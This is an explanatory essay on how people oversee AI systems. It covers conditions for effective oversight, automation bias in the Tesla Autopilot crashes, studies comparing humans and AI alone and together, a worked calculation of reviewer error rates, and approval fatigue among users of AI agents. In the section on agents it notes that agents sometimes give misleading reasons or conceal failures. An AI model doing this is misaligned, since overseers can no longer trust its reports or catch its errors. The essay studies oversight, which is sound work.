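The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but Green objected in a survey of policies that people may be unable to provide it. To judge whether a particular reviewer can, we need to know what the job demands. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set out what a person needs in order to reduce it reliably.

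### Four conditions

On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a difference to the risk. A worker whose stop button is disconnected from the robot lacks it, and so does anyone who can only watch. How much a person needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an admissions program may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as sending objections to a mailbox that nobody reads.

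*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. The tactical director who ordered his Patriot launchers to ready status had plenty of power over them, but he did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would cause.

*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep can also make a person's mind wander.

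Too little time can undermine the conditions in this scheme, although time is not a separate condition. A reviewer with only a few seconds to take in a warning may not understand it. Even a reviewer who understands it may be unable to press the override button if the override works for only a fraction of a second.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a failure with a racist who oversees a university's admissions program and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour. A more ordinary case is a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also check the hiring program for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

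Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" to meet the conditions, because a factory and a university need different amounts. A bigger difficulty is that epistemic access includes the hardest part of the reviewer's job, which is knowing that an output is wrong and what to do about it. It is therefore hard to establish that reviewers have epistemic access without first seeing which errors they catch. The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will succeed.

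### Oversight as a control loop

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and 18 co-authors, including Baum and Laux, break the work into smaller steps. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They model it as an engineering control loop, in which the overseer monitors the system, compares what it does with the goals of oversight, decides whether to step in, and then monitors the result.

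They list five preconditions for this loop to work, three for monitoring and two for intervening. The failures in this table are invented to fit one of their examples, a program that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Precondition | What it asks | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the right information reach the overseer? | The hospital has a new scanner that confuses the program, and nobody tells the radiologist |
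| Information detection | Does the overseer notice it? | The screen shows the program's low confidence in small type, and the radiologist misses it |
| Information interpretation | Does the overseer understand it? | The radiologist takes "low confidence" to mean "probably no bleeding" |
| Oversight capability | Is the overseer able to act? | A junior doctor sees the mistake but has no authority to change the report |
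| Intervention feasibility | Is there a workable way to act? | Switching the program off at night would leave nobody to pick out the urgent scans |

The list divides epistemic access more finely than Sterz and colleagues do. This is useful because each failure needs a different fix. For example, training can help a radiologist who misreads the confidence figure, but not one who never hears about the new scanner and only needs a memo.

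No one person has to meet all five preconditions. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer looks for trends over weeks, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained. A month of figures might make the problem with the new scanner obvious even if no single scan reveals it.

Sharing the work of oversight creates its own risks. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four uses of AI. In one, a hiring system with two overseers, they found that each might leave the checking to the other. These trials suggest that people can use the framework to find gaps in oversight, but the researchers did not measure whether filling the gaps reduced harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems in which many AI agents interact.

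### Automation bias and the Autopilot crashes

A person with the power and information to oversee a system may still fail to check it because of automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

A reliable system encourages complacency, though the word suggests a character flaw. If a program is nearly always right, it is rational for the person overseeing it to focus on something else. When nothing bad happens for months, this habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Bainbridge described much the same problem in the control rooms of the early 1980s.

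In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation and so not paying attention. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting the driver disengage from driving for so long.

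In March 2018, another Tesla steered itself out of its lane and into a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The regulator judged that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

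These drivers could have braked, and the hazard was often visible through the windscreen. Of the four conditions, they mainly lacked self-control. But the crash count doesn't show how often drivers stop paying attention, or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because it leaves out the journeys that ended safely. The evidence is also partly out of date, because the crashes happened before the December 2023 recall added stronger alerts. When NHTSA closed the case, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

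### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Crash reports only cover failures, so they can't show whether a person improves a system's results on average. To find that out, researchers have to measure how well people do alone, the AI does alone, and the two do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured all three. It expressed their 370 results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary).

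People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If only task performance had mattered, it would have been better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54.

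One experiment used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got only 55% right, the AI again got 73%, and together they got 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

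In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to a reviewer who signs off a program's recommendations. They are discouraging for any organisation that bought a program because it outperforms the staff.

This meta-analysis does not establish that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, although Wilson and colleagues infer this from it. A person working with a very good AI can do worse than that AI alone and still do better than the same person with a worse AI. In the meta-analysis, people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was better than they were.

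The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did better by 0.19. The gain for creation tasks was uncertain, with only 34 results and a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

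Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easy to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person chose. Approving a loan refusal, confirming a target and answering an agent's permission prompt are decision tasks in this sense.

Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's output and showing them the AI's confidence level, made no significant difference on average.

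The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested systems much older than today's and are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The pattern may last longer, because it depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The 2025 Stanford study of doctors and a diagnostic system fits the pattern, but a single later study is limited support. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. A person who slightly lowers a program's average accuracy may still be worth having as an overseer if they stop its rare disasters, which experiments like these would seldom include.

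### Judging the score and judging the defendant

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) looked more closely at how people use a program's advice. American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear or commit a crime. Green and Chen trained a model on the records of 47,141 released defendants, and it was about as accurate as tools in use. In June 2018, they asked 554 people, recruited online, to each estimate the risk for 25 real defendants. Some saw only a description of the defendant, and the others also saw the model's score.

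Participants earned more for better estimates. If p is the predicted probability of a violation and y is what happened (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the reward was

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Someone who gave a 30% risk to a defendant who then complied earned 0.91, and someone who said 80% earned 0.36.

| | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
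| Compliant defendants rated high-risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but most of them would have done better by copying it. Those who felt more confident in their predictions did worse. People's opinions of the score's accuracy had no detectable relation to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access even with the information on the screen, because they couldn't tell a good prediction from a bad one.

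Participants also added a bias that a test of the score alone would not have found. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, its upward influence on their predictions was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Their predictions were higher than the score in 30% of cases involving black defendants and 22% of those involving white defendants. Part of the reason seems to be that participants double-counted factors such as prior convictions, which the score already included and which were more common among the black defendants.

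*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk on the two researchers' joint experiments, reports that seeing a score also made participants more averse to risk. A score may therefore affect how cautious people are as well as what they predict.

The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score before deciding on release. Green and Chen report that the score recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants. The rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level, so these judges mostly did not defer to the program. People can also rely on a program too little, though these figures don't show whether the judges were right.

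### A shift of 400 cases

A reviewer who relies too much on a program lets its errors through, and one who relies too little adds new ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program decides 400 cases in an eight-hour shift and gets 3% of them wrong. One reviewer checks them all, with 72 seconds for each. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones, the review corrects 6 errors and adds about 8.

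| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer overturns | 0 | 7.8 (2% of 388) |
| Total errors | 12 | 13.8 |

With the reviewer, about 14 errors remain, compared with 12 without. The reviewer is right about 98% of the program's 388 correct decisions, but wrongly changing the other 2% adds about 8 errors, which is more than the reviewer removes from the original 12.

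To find the break-even point, call the program's error rate e, the share of errors the reviewer catches c, and the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns f. Review reduces the number of errors only if the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

which is the same as

f < c × e / (1 − e)

With c at 0.5 and e at 0.03, the limit is 0.015 / 0.97, or about 1.5%. If this reviewer overturned only 1% of the correct decisions, about 10 errors would remain instead of 14.

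The limit becomes stricter as the program improves. Suppose a new version gets 1% of cases wrong, which is four a day. A reviewer who still catches half of those errors can now overturn no more than about 0.5% of the program's correct decisions without adding more errors than they remove. If they still overturn 2%, about ten errors a day will remain, compared with four from the program alone. This is one way human review could make an AI that outperforms people less accurate.

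Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious may not help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which a person has to separate real signs of trouble from noise. A reviewer who steps in at the slightest doubt will catch more errors but will usually overturn more correct decisions too. The reviewer needs better information or more skill to make fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other.

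The override rate is also a poor guide. This reviewer overturns about 14 of the 400 decisions, or 3.4%, and more than half of those overrides are mistakes. An auditor who knew that the program gets 3% of decisions wrong might still think the override rate was about right.

The calculation treats every error as equally serious, which may be wrong. If the program decides on urgent treatment, a wrongful refusal may matter far more than a wrongful approval. If each error the reviewer catches is five times as serious as each one the reviewer adds, the limit on f rises fivefold, to about 7.7%, and a reviewer who overturns 2% does clearly more good than harm. A hospital therefore has to decide how serious each kind of error is before it can judge whether review works.

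### Overseeing chatbots and agents

Most of this evidence concerns programs that give a single prediction. Systems built on language models produce long conversations or long sequences of actions, which take more time to check.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not count the mistakes the tutors caught.

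The tutors had enough freedom and found the workload manageable. They complained that the task was repetitive, that nobody had made the goal clear, and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another. The tutors talked about the oversight task less and less as the term went on.

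In week nine, the researchers changed the interface in six ways. Tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

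The tutors liked choosing their conversations, and sharing them gave the group a sense of community. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and what the system does next.

In control engineering terms, the tutors were working open-loop, meaning they didn't see the effects of their actions. The lecturer had a good reason for this, which was to check the quality of the comments before they affected students. But the arrangement gave the tutors little causal power for most of the term, which could plausibly have reduced their motivation. With eight participants and low stakes, we can't infer from the study how common the problem is. Faas and colleagues expect more jobs of this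 kind, though, as organisations use AI systems that produce more than anyone can check live.

People who use AI agents have the opposite problem. Their answers take effect at once, but the agent keeps asking for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have answered many prompts stop attending to what they are approving. These users also have their own work to finish, so they have a motive to let the agent continue. To judge a request properly, they may need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next command will affect. The agent's account won't always help, because agents sometimes give misleading reasons or conceal failures.

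Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with experienced developers, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise, suggest that people rely on shortcuts to oversee agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests miss a fault.

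This evidence describes how people review, and much of it consists of developers' own reports. Neither it nor Anthropic's published overall approval rate measures the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. Their evidence comes largely from studies of people who rely on AI to do tasks, such as writing essays, rather than people whose job is to check it. The claim is plausible, given what Bainbridge found about plant operators, but for agents it is still mostly a prediction. They add that if developers train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals may teach those models that bad actions are acceptable.

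### What can improve review

The same literature also includes cases of operators catching automated systems' errors, and several changes to the reviewer's work seem to help people oversee these systems.

One is to have people form their own opinion before they see the program's. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in March 2019 with 1,156 people who judged defendants and 732 who judged loans. Each participant made 40 predictions under one of six conditions:

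- no score
- the score alone
- the score already filled in as the default answer
- the score with an explanation
- the score, followed by news of what really happened in each case
- the participant's own prediction first, then the score and a chance to revise

The last of these gave the most accurate predictions in both settings. Every way of presenting the score reliably improved accuracy compared with having no score, except the one that told participants the outcomes. That exception is surprising because feedback is a common form of training.

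Even so, participants could not reliably judge how accurate they or the score had been under any condition, and bias persisted in the predictions about defendants. Judging first also takes time, and a reviewer with 72 seconds for a case can hardly read the file, reach a decision and then compare it with the program's. According to Sterz and colleagues, people also like a system less when it forces them to think for themselves first.

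Another change is to give the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a screening tool flags 80 of the day's 400 decisions as doubtful, and that these include nine of the 12 errors. The reviewer now has six minutes for each. Even if the extra time doesn't improve the reviewer's accuracy, they still correct half of the nine errors and wrongly change 2% of the 71 correct decisions, which adds about 1.4 new errors. About nine errors remain, compared with 12 without review and 14 when the same person reviewed everything.

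This works because errors are more common among the doubtful cases, so each override is more likely to be right. But nobody looks at the three errors outside that group, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of the other cases.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related method for classification programs. The program produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is final. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In certain tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

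Training can also help, particularly if it exposes people to the system's errors before they meet them at work, but studies have found inconsistent benefits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating reviewers to protect their attention, and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue.

An overseer's motives are harder to influence through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions from doing the job badly. But it argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

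### When accuracy is not the point

An organisation may want a responsible person even if that person doesn't reduce the number of errors. Someone has to hear an applicant's side, explain a refusal and correct it if new facts emerge. Appeals also help screen decisions, because applicants challenge the ones they believe are wrong and may bring information the program never had, but this doesn't help people who don't appeal.

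Sterz and colleagues' account implies that a reviewer who is there only to take responsibility needs no less time or authority than one who has to catch errors. They hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. These are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. The fourth, fitting intentions, is not required for responsibility. On this view, the clerk with 72 seconds for each case may not be responsible for much, though easy to blame.

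*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study of oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The study measured what people felt, which doesn't settle whether they were responsible. But a company that wants its reviewers to take responsibility seriously would be unwise to give them decisions they can't affect.

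*Don't blame me* also suggests that limited knowledge and influence may matter less when oversight is meant only to improve performance, but that seems doubtful for people who review finished decisions. Green and Chen's participants could change any prediction, and they probably did worse than the score because they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

Holding reviewers accountable can make them more careful, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to examine it. But it can also discourage them from acting on their doubts. If a lender requires a written report only when a reviewer overturns a refusal, a reviewer with a long queue has a good reason to let doubtful refusals stand.
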